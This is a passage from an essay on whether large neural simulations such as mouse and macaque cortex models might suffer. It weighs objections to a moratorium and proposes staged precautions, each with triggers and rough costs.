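The calculation looks different for software that people can copy. If a drug company ran 10,000 copies of the model for a simulated day each, the same probabilities would give

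$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 \times 86{,}400 = 432{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or five days of expected suffering. This is far beyond today's computers, since one copy of the mouse cortex occupies most of Fugaku. It does show that the number of runs should affect how much caution is appropriate. (A slow computer does not add to the total if experience follows simulated time, because the model goes through the same sequence of states however long each one takes to compute.)

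Caution could also harm animals. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, expects computer simulations to replace many animal experiments, and a ban that delayed good models by ten years would mean ten more years of those experiments. This is a strong objection to Metzinger's moratorium if it covers brain simulations. It is weaker against smaller precautions, and weaker still for models that cannot yet replace any animals. Researchers would have to compare the mouse cortex model with recordings of seizures in living mice before anyone could trust it to predict the course of a seizure.

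Delays from review would also hurt ordinary research. If every change that Rimehaug and colleagues made while tuning their model had needed a committee's approval, the work would have been impossible. Review makes more sense for a new kind of model or experiment than for individual runs.

Concern can also be misplaced. Butlin and Lappas warn that misguided efforts to protect AI systems could take attention and resources away from people. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth worries that if we "sell our minds too cheaply" to machines, we will overestimate them and underestimate ourselves. A laboratory that published an elaborate welfare policy for a model of V1 might mislead the public into thinking that the model probably feels something.

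These objections are convincing against a ban on present models, but they don't rule out precautions that require little effort. Some supporters of brain emulation want such precautions too. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) recommends building insect emulations partly so that researchers can develop ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human. Bradley and Saad add that useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has a financial incentive to discount the emulations' interests.

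### Steps, triggers and costs

Builders could adopt precautions in stages, starting with those that cost almost nothing. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Step | Trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of the feedback tests, including which ones nobody has tried | A stimulus reaches a second simulated area | About 41 hours of computing for the clustered macaque model |
| Publish a short statement of which parts of the pain and arousal systems the model includes | The model covers a whole cortex | A few days of writing |
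| Record the total simulated time and stop runaway activity automatically | Researchers simulate a disease or seizure in a model with closed loops | Some programming, and the loss of some data |
| Consult outside neuroscientists and ethicists | The model passes the first four tests, or its builders plan to add a brainstem | One or two months |
| Obtain an independent review | Builders propose to add circuits for pain or emotion | Three to six months, and possibly a refusal |
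| Pause the work and restrict access to the model | Reviewers find a realistic possibility that it suffers | Months or years of lost research |

The clustered macaque model has already reached the first trigger, and the mouse cortex model has reached the second. For the macaque model, the builders could publish just the size of V1's late response with and without feedback. A failure would be as useful as a pass, because it would give them a specific reason to think the model lacks what Lamme's theory requires.

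Both statements would also help with public communication, in which Butlin and Lappas ask organisations to avoid overconfidence in either direction. Calling a model a "digital mouse brain" overstates what it is, while anyone who says "it is only a simulation" assumes an answer to a question that philosophers still dispute.

A plan to add pain circuits should trigger a review even if the model has failed the visual tests. Those tests don't measure pain, and Lamme's theory may be false. Leaving a circuit out is also much easier than deciding what to do with a model that may already be suffering.

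Butlin and Lappas suggest borrowing from the three Rs of animal research (replacement, reduction and refinement). Reviewers of simulations could ask whether a single area or a simpler model would answer the question, and how many runs the researchers need. To refine the experiment, the researchers could replace the activity returning from higher areas with a recording. If Lamme is right, this would remove the interaction that produces experience. It might not affect a study of how current flows through one area.

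Restricting access is the hardest step because much of the software is already public. Butlin and Lappas recommend that researchers generally not release full technical details of a system they believe to be conscious, so builders would need to consider this before publishing a model with pain circuits. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, where no committee would know about them. Simulating a whole cortex in this much detail still needs a machine like Fugaku, and the centres that run such machines could ask about pain circuits, simulated disease and outside review when researchers apply for computing time.
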